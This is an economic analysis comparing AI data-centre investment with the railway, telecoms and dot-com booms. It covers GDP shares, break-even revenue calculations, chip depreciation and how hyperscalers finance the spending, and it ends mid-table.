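Two booms overlapped in the late 1990s. Telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable, and businesses of all kinds bought computers and software. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, Tunguz puts the peak in telecoms spending at 1.2% of GDP in 2000. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a later figure from Van Nieuwerburgh, for telecoms and fibre, that averages 1.10% of GDP from 1996 to 2003. The two figures probably count different things, since an average that includes the collapse should be well below the peak. Ahamed counts all investment in information technology, which rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000.

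Both booms ended after technology shares began to fall in 2000. Telecoms companies had laid far more cable than their customers needed. The newsletter article *Financed Like Utilities* says that only about 3% of fibre capacity was in use and puts the losses from the telecoms bust at about $2 trillion. The Overshoot calls the aftermath a catastrophe for American business investment and employment, but adds that the fibre network is still in use.

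Investors who owned a broad range of American shares and kept them did better. Goldman Sachs dates the productivity boom from computers and the internet to 1996–2005 and finds that shares made moderate gains over the whole period, despite the crash.

### How AI compares with these booms

The best-known comparison comes from Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, who wrote in July 2025 that spending on AI data centres as a share of GDP was probably about 20% of the railways' peak (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kedrosky also said that AI had already passed the telecoms peak of the dot-com years, Lichtenberg reported. The British political website Counterfire puts AI spending at 1.2% of GDP and the railway peak at 6%, which is consistent with the 20% figure.

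That comparison is now out of date. Goldman estimates AI spending at 1.8% of GDP for 2026, which is between 30% and 40% of the railways' peak, depending on whether that peak was 6% or nearly 5% of GDP.

Goldman's view has also changed as spending has grown. In October 2025, the bank considered AI investment modest because it was below 1% of GDP, compared with 2% to 5% during the railway, electrification and dot-com booms, according to eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*. By August 2026, the bank was predicting in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* that AI investment would enter that range in 2027. It still regards that level of investment as normal for a major new technology.

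In June 2026, TS Lombard predicted that AI would overtake the railways as the biggest infrastructure project in American history, Roeloffs reports. The firm estimates AI spending at 2% of GDP, which is already close to the railways' average over two decades but less than half their peak. In inflation-adjusted dollars, AI spending passed railway spending long ago, because the nineteenth-century economy was so small. Tunguz puts railway spending in its biggest year at $18 billion in 2025 prices.

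The highest estimate comes from Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, whose September draft projects American AI investment of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for railways from 1870 to 1890. If AI investment is 1.8% of GDP in 2026 and was no higher in 2025, it would have to rise to an average of at least 4.2% from 2027 to 2032 to match the projection.

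Columbia Business School describes an earlier version of this projection, 2.8% of GDP, as larger than the railway boom "at its peak". But Van Nieuwerburgh's railway figure is an average, and the peak was about twice that average.

### Why the ranking changes

The table shows how much the comparison depends on the measure. All figures are percentages of American GDP.

| Measure | AI | Railways | Late 1990s |
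|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz, one year | 1.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 (telecoms) |
| Goldman Sachs, peak | 1.8 in 2026, 2.8 in 2028 | within 2 to 5 | within 2 to 5 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft, average | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 (telecoms) |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft, average | 3.63 | 2.24 | 1.10 (telecoms) |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, rise during the boom | about 1 | not included | about 2 (all information technology) |
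| Aldasoro and colleagues, level of all information technology investment | 5 | not included | slightly less than 5 |

The last two rows come from the same work but rank the AI and dot-com booms differently. Investment in data centres and chip factories had grown to about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, half the size of the 1990s increase in information technology investment. When Aldasoro and colleagues count all information technology investment in both periods, today's level is slightly higher than the 2000 peak. Much of today's total is unrelated to AI, so the first comparison is more informative, although it is out of date because AI investment has grown a lot since mid-2025.

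Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison has a different problem. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the historical figures were calculated on different bases, and that the railway estimate may be too low because it excludes locomotives and other rolling stock. The AI figure includes the equivalent equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that servers and other computing hardware make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, with buildings and power making up the rest. Without the hardware, the projected average for AI would be about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure.

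Even a single researcher's estimates can change quickly. Between his March and September drafts, Van Nieuwerburgh cut his estimate for electrification by more than half and raised the one for telecoms by more than a third. Telecoms went from being the smaller boom to being twice as large as electrification. He also lowered his estimate for interstate highways from 1.6% to 1.1%.

The GDP figures for the nineteenth century are uncertain too. BEA's annual figures start in 1929. For earlier years, historians estimate GDP from censuses, mostly taken ten years apart, and fill the gaps with partial records such as harvests and prices, so the estimate for any single year is unreliable. Ahamed's figures imply that GDP was a little over $8 billion when railway spending peaked at $400 million. If GDP was $6.7 billion instead, the same spending was 6% of GDP, which would be enough to explain the gap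 between the two common estimates of the peak.

The spending figures also contain errors. Railway promoters often paid inflated prices to construction companies they owned, so railway accounts can exaggerate what the track cost to build. These problems affect a long-run average less than a peak, and estimates of the American railway average agree fairly well, at 2.2% to 2.5% of GDP.

### Whether larger booms have worse endings

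Four of the booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compare show how loosely size and outcome are connected:

| Boom | Rise in investment, share of GDP | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian mining, 2005–12 | more than 5% | Slower growth but no recession |
| Japanese commercial property, 1984–91 | more than 5% | A banking crisis and years of weak growth |
| American computing and telecoms, 1994–2000 | about 2% | A recession in 2001 |
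| American shale oil, ending in 2014 | about 1% | Many bankruptcies among oil companies but no recession |

Australia and Japan had booms of similar size that ended very differently. Japanese banks had lent heavily against property, so falling prices damaged the whole financial system. In Australia, large mining companies took much of the loss, while new mines kept exporting and a weaker currency helped other industries.

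Across the six earlier booms, economic growth averaged more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it. The dot-com bust looks especially bad by this measure partly because growth in the late 1990s had been so fast, though the 2001 recession itself was mild. Aldasoro and colleagues also find little evidence that investment booms, even those driven by new technology, raise growth over the following five years.

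Six booms are too few to rule out a link between a boom's size and the damage that follows. The sizes aren't strictly comparable either, because the Japanese figure covers all private investment except housing, while the AI figure covers only data centres and chip factories.

Government projects can be just as large without risking a financial crash. Spending on interstate highways peaked at 2.0% of GDP in 1964, according to Tunguz, slightly above Goldman's estimate for AI in 2026, and declined as the network neared completion. Fuel taxes paid for most of it, and the roads had no shareholders. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging the risks of AI, which depends on private investors expecting a profit.

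Private investors have usually done worse. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea identified about 200 booms that required a lot of physical construction or equipment. Three-quarters of them ended in a bust, with shares falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

That failure rate is high, though it may be overstated if less dramatic booms left fewer records. One of the study's busts, among British bicycle makers in the 1890s, is another reason to doubt that size matters. The industry was far too small to threaten the national economy, but its investors still lost money because they had paid too much for the shares.

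### Why new technologies attract too much investment

Ahamed argues that companies can overinvest even when they know the industry is building too much. Suppose a new market will be worth $100 billion to whichever company wins it, and five companies must each spend $25 billion to compete. If they are equally matched, each has a one-in-five chance, worth $20 billion, so none should enter. But if the managers of each company think they have a 30% chance, all five will enter and spend $125 billion competing for a $100 billion market.

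American railways did much the same when they built parallel lines between the same towns. In *Railroaded*, quoted by Counterfire, the historian Richard White blames the transcontinental lines for two depressions and many bankruptcies.

The economist Carlota Perez sees overbuilding as a normal stage in the spread of a technology. In Perez's account, investors first invest heavily in infrastructure, far ahead of the businesses that will use it. A crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the economy over several decades. The investment firm Alhambra Partners applies the same pattern to AI. The pattern fits railways and the internet well, but it is much easier to recognise after a crash. An investor who sold technology shares in 1996 because they expected a crash would have missed four years of gains before it came.

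Shares can also soar and crash without anyone making a mistake. The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that the risk of a new technology changes as it spreads. At first the risk affects only a few companies, so investors who own many different shares will pay a high price for a small chance of enormous success. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its setbacks hurt all their investments at once. Investors then want a higher return for that risk, so they pay less for the shares, even if the technology is succeeding. If this is right, a crash in AI shares would not prove that companies had built too many data centres.

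A useful technology can also justify spending a large share of GDP on it, and on Goldman's figures, the AI spending so far is easy to defend. The bank estimates that widespread use of AI could add $20 trillion to the American economy, of which $8 trillion would be income for companies, eWeek reports. Goldman expects worldwide AI investment since 2022 to total $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026.

The case is weaker for the much larger spending that Van Nieuwerburgh projects. His $10.3 trillion exceeds the $8 trillion, although an exact comparison would have to adjust both amounts for when the money is spent or earned. The $8 trillion would also be shared among all companies that benefit from AI, and the owners of data centres might receive only a small part. Many investors in railways and fibre networks lost money even though the networks were very useful to farmers, shopkeepers and internet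 companies.

Some conditions are better than in earlier booms. Warren and Gildea note that companies in past busts built ahead of demand from paying customers, which AI companies have not done so far. Goldman Sachs finds that corporate profit margins have risen during the AI boom, whereas they fell in the late 1990s. But good current profits are only limited reassurance if companies are building for demand several years away.

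### How long the assets last

Railway track and fibre-optic cable can last for decades, while AI chips may be worth replacing after a few years. Kedrosky considered this the most striking difference between AI and the railways, because data-centre owners have to keep buying new hardware to protect their profits.

Short-lived assets leave less behind after a bust. Companies that bought unused fibre cheaply after 2001 could wait years for internet traffic to grow. The owner of an idle data centre can't wait that long, because newer chips will soon do the same work at a lower cost. The buildings and power connections last longer, but they make up about a third of the original cost, and some may become outdated too. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a rack of ordinary servers often used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can use well over 100. Many older data centres can't power or cool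 such racks without extensive rebuilding.

Excess capacity also disappears sooner when equipment has a short life. Suppose data centres can supply 100 units of computing but customers want only 60. If chips last five years and a fifth of the original stock wears out each year, the surplus will be gone two years after companies stop buying. With railway track that lasts 50 years, it would take 20 years. Prices and profits could therefore recover sooner after an AI bust than they did for the railways, but a two-year halt in chip purchases would make investment fall very sharply.

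The difference in lifespan also affects comparisons of annual spending. If GDP stays constant, a country that spends 2.5% of it on track each year for 20 years ends up with track that cost half a year's GDP. If it spends the same share on chips that last five years, the chips in use at any time will have cost at most an eighth of a year's GDP. Railway construction had to slow down once the country had enough track, but spending on AI could stay high for decades without creating an ever-larger surplus, because most of it would go on replacements.

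## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

If worldwide AI investment continues at its 2026 pace, repaying it would eventually take about $2.2 trillion of revenue a year, roughly ten times what AI services seem to bring in now. Revenue could reach that level in a little over five years if it keeps growing as fast as the cloud-computing market has lately, but few industries have grown that fast for that long. Whether revenue can repay the investment also depends on how long AI chips stay valuable and how much of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs.

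### The break-even calculation

A company that builds a data centre has to recover the cost, plus the return its investors require, before the equipment stops being useful. The revenue it needs is:

required yearly revenue = outlay × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ) ÷ operating margin

Here *r* is the required yearly return and *T* is the asset's life in years. The fraction containing *r*, which banks also use to calculate mortgage payments, spreads the cost and the return over *T* equal instalments. The operating margin in this formula is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. It leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, because the instalments already cover the equipment. Published operating margins are lower because companies subtract depreciation before reporting them.

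For $600 billion, roughly a year of American AI investment, the calculation goes like this:

1. With a 10% return and a five-year life, the fraction is 0.264, so the owners need $158 billion a year after running costs.
2. With a 60% margin, they need revenue of $264 billion a year.
3. If they spend another $600 billion every year, five years' worth of equipment is in use at any time, and the total comes to about $1.3 trillion a year.

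That total equals 6% of American consumer spending, but American households would pay only a small part of it, because the customers are worldwide and most of the money comes from businesses.

The next table varies the life and the margin. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year and assume outlays of $600 billion and a 10% return.

| Life of the assets | One outlay, 40% margin | One outlay, 60% margin | One outlay, 80% margin | All outlays in use, 60% margin |
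|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 603 | 402 | 302 | 1,206 |
| 5 years | 396 | 264 | 198 | 1,319 |
| 7 years | 308 | 205 | 154 | 1,438 |

Each purchase is easier to repay if the equipment lasts longer. But if companies keep spending $600 billion a year, a longer life slightly raises the total revenue they need each year, because they have more equipment in use and investors want a return on all of it. They also have more computing to sell, and each seven-year chip needs to earn only about half as much a year as a three-year chip.

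These figures assume that everything in a data centre lasts five years. If the buildings and power equipment, which make up a third of the cost, last 20 years instead, the amount needed each year to repay one outlay falls from $264 billion to $215 billion.

A 60% margin may be too high, though, when an AI company sells services that run on rented computers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm, so about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went on computing. If the data-centre owners kept 80% of that after running costs, they had 46 cents of the customer's dollar to repay their investment. At that margin, a $600 billion outlay requires $340 billion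 a year in customer revenue.

### Revenue without double counting

People compare AI spending mostly with the revenue reported by cloud providers, which rent out computing, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Business | Revenue | Growth over a year | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
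| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | about 1,100% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | about 10 | not published | −13.5 |

The cloud figures come from Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. Anthropic's figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies revenue of about $10 billion for OpenAI. The figure for OpenAI's operating loss is from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

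The revenue column adds up to $137 billion, but that total counts some payments twice. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon keeps $20 as a commission, and Anthropic pays it another $50 to rent computers. Anthropic reports the full $100 as revenue and treats the commission as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If Amazon reports its $70 as revenue too, the total is $170, although the customer spent only $100.

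Totals for the whole cloud market have the same problem. Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest providers, so adding Anthropic's sales to the $168 billion would count some of them twice.

Much cloud revenue also has nothing to do with AI, since companies rent servers for websites and databases. A rough estimate of AI revenue can allow for both problems:

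1. The three cloud businesses together took in $39 billion more than in the third quarter of 2025. Assume that AI accounts for the whole increase.
2. Anthropic's computing bill was about $10 billion. Subtracting it, as if all of it went to these three, leaves $29 billion.
3. Adding the $27 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI earned gives $56 billion for the quarter, or about $225 billion a year.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It doesn't subtract OpenAI's computing bill, which inflates it, and any growth in ordinary cloud services would inflate it further. But it leaves out the AI services that cloud providers were already selling in 2025, the revenue of smaller providers, and the value of chips that companies use themselves. Meta, for example, doesn't rent computing to outsiders, so it has to recover its spending mainly through advertising.

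The revenue estimate is global, so it should be compared with global spending. By Goldman Sachs's figures, companies had invested about $0.8 trillion worldwide by the end of 2025 and will have invested $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Assuming a five-year asset life, a 10% return and a 60% margin, recovering the smaller amount requires revenue of about $350 billion a year, and recovering the larger requires about $790 billion. Today's revenue is nearly two-thirds of the first requirement and less than a third of the second. The first is the fairer test for now because many of the data centres that companies paid for in 2026 are not yet running.

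Continuing to invest $1 trillion a year would raise the requirement to $2.2 trillion. If AI revenue grew by 55% a year, the rate Synergy reports for the cloud market, it would reach that amount in a little over five years. At 30% a year, it would take almost nine years.

### OpenAI's flat sales in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, around the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. In October, according to Huxiu, OpenAI expected to end the year at $70 billion or more. That seemed realistic because its revenue had just grown by almost 50% in one quarter.

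Annualised revenue is an informal measure that a company can base on a quarter, a month or even a day of sales. Landymore says OpenAI's version combines active subscriptions with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, equivalent to about $40 billion a year, so the $50 billion figure is based on a faster rate of sales than the company achieved that quarter.

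Competition is a more likely cause of the stall in sales than the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which the reports partly blame. OpenAI released those models on 17 November, when sales had already been flat for weeks, so their reception can't explain most of the stall. Customers who connect AI models to their own software can switch models easily, and Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 received only 5.9% of their spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

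If OpenAI mainly lost sales to Anthropic and Google, its stall is weak evidence about total demand. Spending on large AI models rose by 40% in October and by 8% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Growth slowed sharply in November, but at 8% a month, spending would still more than double in a year.

Some other parts of OpenAI's business are growing. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, and annualised advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But these gains are small compared with its costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

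### A rack that pays for itself in a year

Carpinelli and colleagues reach a much more favourable result by calculating the return on a single rack, a cabinet of servers. The rack holds 72 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It costs $3 million, or $4.5 million including its share of the land, building, electrical systems and cooling.

In October 2025, cloud companies quoted hourly prices equivalent to $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs were about $190,000. On those numbers, an owner who rented the rack out all the time would recover the $4.5 million in five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a payback period of around a year, because this calculation leaves out management costs, idle hours, broken chips and discounts for long contracts.

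Those omissions could matter a great deal, so the result is worth testing with worse numbers. If the lower rent fell by half and customers used the rack only half the time, the rack would bring in $1.65 million a year. After running costs, it would pay for itself in about three years. An owner who also needed a 10% return would wait almost four years, still less than the five-year life in the break-even calculation.

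The result is worse if rents keep falling. If the rack starts at that reduced income and its rent then drops 30% a year as newer chips come out, the owner would recover only $3.6 million in five years. The building, land and power equipment, which cost $1.5 million, would still be worth something, but the investment would have earned little or nothing.

Actual AI revenue, estimated at $225 billion a year, is much closer to what the pessimistic test implies than to what the quoted prices imply. If all $0.8 trillion of AI investment up to the end of 2025 earned as much per dollar as the rack does at the lower quoted rent, it would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year, or about five times the estimate. In the pessimistic test, with half the price and half the use, it would bring in about $290 billion.

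Long contracts probably explain part of this gap. Anthropic states in its accounts that computing it rents at short notice costs "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Companies also use many chips to train models or run their own products, which earns no rent. A one-year payback period may therefore be right for a rack rented out by the hour during a shortage, but it doesn't describe the whole industry.

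Prices in 2026 give a similar result. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a site that compares more than 35 providers, listed chips of the kind in this rack from $6.22 an hour in September. At that price the rack would earn $3.9 million a year and pay for itself in about 15 months. The price is about 40% below the lowest quotation from October 2025, which works out at $10.50 per chip. Prices may not have fallen that much, because GPUTable shows the cheapest offer it can find, and some of its listings are for computers that the provider can take back at any time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour in late November for the B200, a chip of the same generation.

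### How fast AI chips lose value

A company that buys a $60,000 server and expects it to last six years charges $10,000 a year against its profits. If it expects the server to last only three years, it charges $20,000 a year. The estimate changes reported profit without changing how much cash the company has spent.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks technology companies are depreciating their AI chips over too many years. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Critics of this accounting argue that Nvidia's frequent new designs make old chips uneconomic long before they break. The heat from constant heavy use may also wear the chips out sooner.

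Amazon has partly accepted this argument. It cut the assumed life of its data-centre equipment from six years to five, citing the fast pace of change in AI. Li Jia of Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were still using about six years, though many investors expected them to follow.

These four companies charge about $116 billion a year for depreciation, compared with capex of about $750 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that capex goes on equipment, this year's purchases alone will add $83 billion a year to depreciation over a six-year life, $100 billion over five years, or $167 billion over three. So even if Burry is wrong, most of what the companies are spending has not yet been deducted from their profits.

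Cooper (*Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026) is not convinced that six years is unreasonable and sees bigger problems in the accounting rules. American rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so one estimate can cover components that wear out at different speeds. Companies also apply a new estimate only to future years and don't correct earlier figures. If the owner of the $60,000 server decides after three years that it will last only five, it has to charge the remaining $30,000 over two years, at $15,000 a year. With a five-year estimate from the start, it would have charged $12,000 every year. Its profits were therefore too high in the first three years and will be too low in the last two.

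Defenders of the longer lives point out that old chips still earn money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive. Owners can also move ageing chips from training new models to easier work.

Rental prices for AI chips so far support the case that revenue can repay the spending. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even at the lower price, a chip rented constantly would earn about $24,000 a year. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October, Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

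But these prices were set during a shortage, when customers will rent almost any chip that works. If computing becomes plentiful, owners will switch off old chips first, because those use more electricity to do the same work. Companies also bought far more chips in 2025 and 2026 than in 2022. When those chips reach the H100's present age, around 2030, owners will be competing to rent out a much larger supply of old chips for less demanding work.

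Rajgopal, an accounting professor, makes a different objection to the defenders' argument. A chip can still be running after six years even if the company overpaid for it, so its survival doesn't show that the investment was worthwhile. Cash is a better guide to that than depreciation. *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was negative in the 12 months to June 2026 for the first time since 2023. Negative free cash flow is normal for a fast-growing business, but replacing chips could keep it low even after the expansion. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than depreciation.

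### The case that demand will be large enough

Optimists can argue that companies have built too little. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, even with capex of $220 billion, and that he expected the same in 2027. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes him calling the demand already in place for 2028 "striking". Chief executives have good reason to say such things to shareholders, but their customers' behaviour supports the claim. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-notice computing in the third quarter, about half its computing bill.

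Anthropic's experience also shows why companies might sensibly build more computing capacity than they are sure they need. A developer that runs out has to pay high prices, limit customers' use or offer them weaker models, and may lose them to competitors. Carpinelli and colleagues note that underinvestment gets much less attention than overinvestment. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that after two years of roughly 1,000% growth, nobody could usefully forecast the third.

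The cloud businesses are earning more profit per dollar of sales as they grow. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud margin rose from 35% to 39% and Google's from 24% to 36%. These margins are after depreciation, but depreciation does not yet fully reflect recent spending.

Businesses that adopt AI have rapidly increased their spending on it. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were paying it about nine times as much as they did then. More than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. They paid about $2.2 million on average and supplied 74% of its revenue. Many other large companies have barely started using AI.

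AI has also spread faster than the internet did. More than a billion people were using AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, while the internet took about 15 years to reach that many.

Falling prices can also help revenue grow, if cheaper models keep making new uses worthwhile. In November 2026, the average price of using large AI models was 39% lower than in October, according to EconoTimes. Customers used 79% more tokens, the pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use, so total spending rose.

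The necessary revenue looks less extreme beside what employers spend on labour. Paying 22 million workers $100,000 each would cost $2.2 trillion, and AI would not have to replace those workers to be worth that much. A 10% productivity gain among 220 million workers who each cost their employers $100,000 a year would be worth the same amount.

### The case that it won't

The sceptics' best argument is that competition will pass most of AI's benefits on to customers, which could happen even if AI is useful. When prices fall by 39%, customers have to use 64% more to keep spending level. Their use rose enough to do that in November, but spending grew only a fifth as fast as in October.

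Anthropic's accounts show the pressure on AI developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contract discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Over the same period, the ratio of its revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72, and its profit margin before share-based pay and charitable donations fell from 19% to 15%. Developers were charging less for their models while paying more for computing, so much of the gain from the shortage of computing capacity went to chip makers and data-centre owners. Those gains will shrink when enough new capacity opens.

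Some of the cloud companies' revenue also comes from customers whose sales don't yet cover their costs. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in a quarter when it sold about $10 billion of services. It pays for much of its computing with investors' money, so the cloud companies' revenue depends partly on investors' confidence as well as on what people will pay for AI.

Household subscriptions alone can't bring in $2.2 trillion a year. At $20 a month, that would take about nine billion subscriptions, which is more than the world's population. Businesses would have to pay most of it, and they will keep paying for years only if AI saves them money or increases their sales.

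There is still little evidence of savings on that scale. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve survey from April 2026 in which most districts reported no significant effect of AI on overall staffing, though some said higher productivity had let many firms delay or reduce hiring. A separate count of layoff announcements attributes 112,713 job cuts to AI, or 24% of the total. If each job cost $100,000 a year, those cuts would save employers about $11 billion a year, or 5% of current AI revenue. The count may exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI for layoffs can please investors. But layoff counts also miss most of the possible benefits, such as work that employees finish sooner and vacancies that companies never advertise. Earlier technologies took years to show up in productivity figures, so the sceptics' evidence is far from conclusive.

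Justifying AI companies' share prices requires even more optimistic assumptions than justifying their data centres. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its sales would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for about four years from their third-quarter level. It would also have to keep 40% to 50% of revenue after the direct costs of running its services. PitchBook estimated that it kept about 44% in the second quarter. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, over 50% more than the valuation PitchBook used.

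## How the spending is financed and what a halt would do

If AI revenue falls short, the losses will fall on whoever financed the data centres. Early in the boom, those were mostly shareholders of the largest technology companies, which built data centres out of profits. In 2026 these companies have borrowed far more and promised trillions of dollars of future payments, so lenders could lose money too. If companies cut American AI investment by half, the direct loss would be between about 0.5% and 0.9% of GDP. A crash in share prices could reduce GDP by about as much again, because households would spend less.

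### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. If it paid from its own profits, its shareholders lose $6 billion, and it has no debt to repay. If a separate firm built the data centre with $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion of loans, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $4 billion. If a technology company had guaranteed the loans, it would have to cover the lenders' $4 billion loss, which would then fall on its own shareholders.

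Losses on loans tend to spread further than losses on shares, because a lender that has lost money often lends less to everyone, including businesses with no connection to AI. That is how falling property prices did so much damage in Japan in the 1990s.

### Cash flow, bonds and share sales

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after running costs but before investment. Epoch AI compared it with capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would reach 100% of operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, up from about 72% a year earlier and 52% the year before that.

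The date is approximate because starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moves it to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and the calculation assumes that new data centres won't make cash flow grow faster. *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow* (Poleg) also points out that the ratio covers everything the companies buy, not only AI equipment. But *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that most American hyperscalers were already spending more than their operations brought in during 2026.

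Oracle has already passed that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028, according to Epoch AI's trends. Microsoft's date is late partly because Epoch AI leaves out finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Microsoft uses them more than the others do, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026).

Borrowing covers much of the gap. The five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). They have also cut back on share buybacks. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. FactSet calculates that the increase in the companies' debt equaled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial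 year and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026.

Four of the five can easily carry this debt, since each owes no more than roughly one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. FactSet attributes Oracle's rising debt to the capacity it has agreed to build for OpenAI, whose sales stopped growing in the autumn. Oracle has also signed leases of 15 to 19 years, totaling almost three times its planned capex for the year to May 2027. If OpenAI couldn't pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords, who need that rent to repay their own lenders.

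Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because it never has to repay the money. Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of shares in June 2026, which FactSet describes as the largest such deal by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI investment, including $10 billion of shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway. Most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards.

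Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If all of that money went to the company, it would pay for about two years of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. The buyers would lose their money if Anthropic failed, but they couldn't force the company into bankruptcy by demanding repayment.

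### Promised payments that don't yet count as debt

A hyperscaler can also promise to rent a data centre that another firm builds. That firm then borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the lease doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's liabilities until the data centre goes into use.

Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owned 80% of the venture, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds yielded 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta's own 30-year bonds, sold in October 2025, paid 0.98 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to IESE Insight, or roughly 5.6% in total. Meta presumably covers the difference through the rent it pays the venture.

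Four counts of such promises give very different totals:

| Count | Companies | Total | What it includes |
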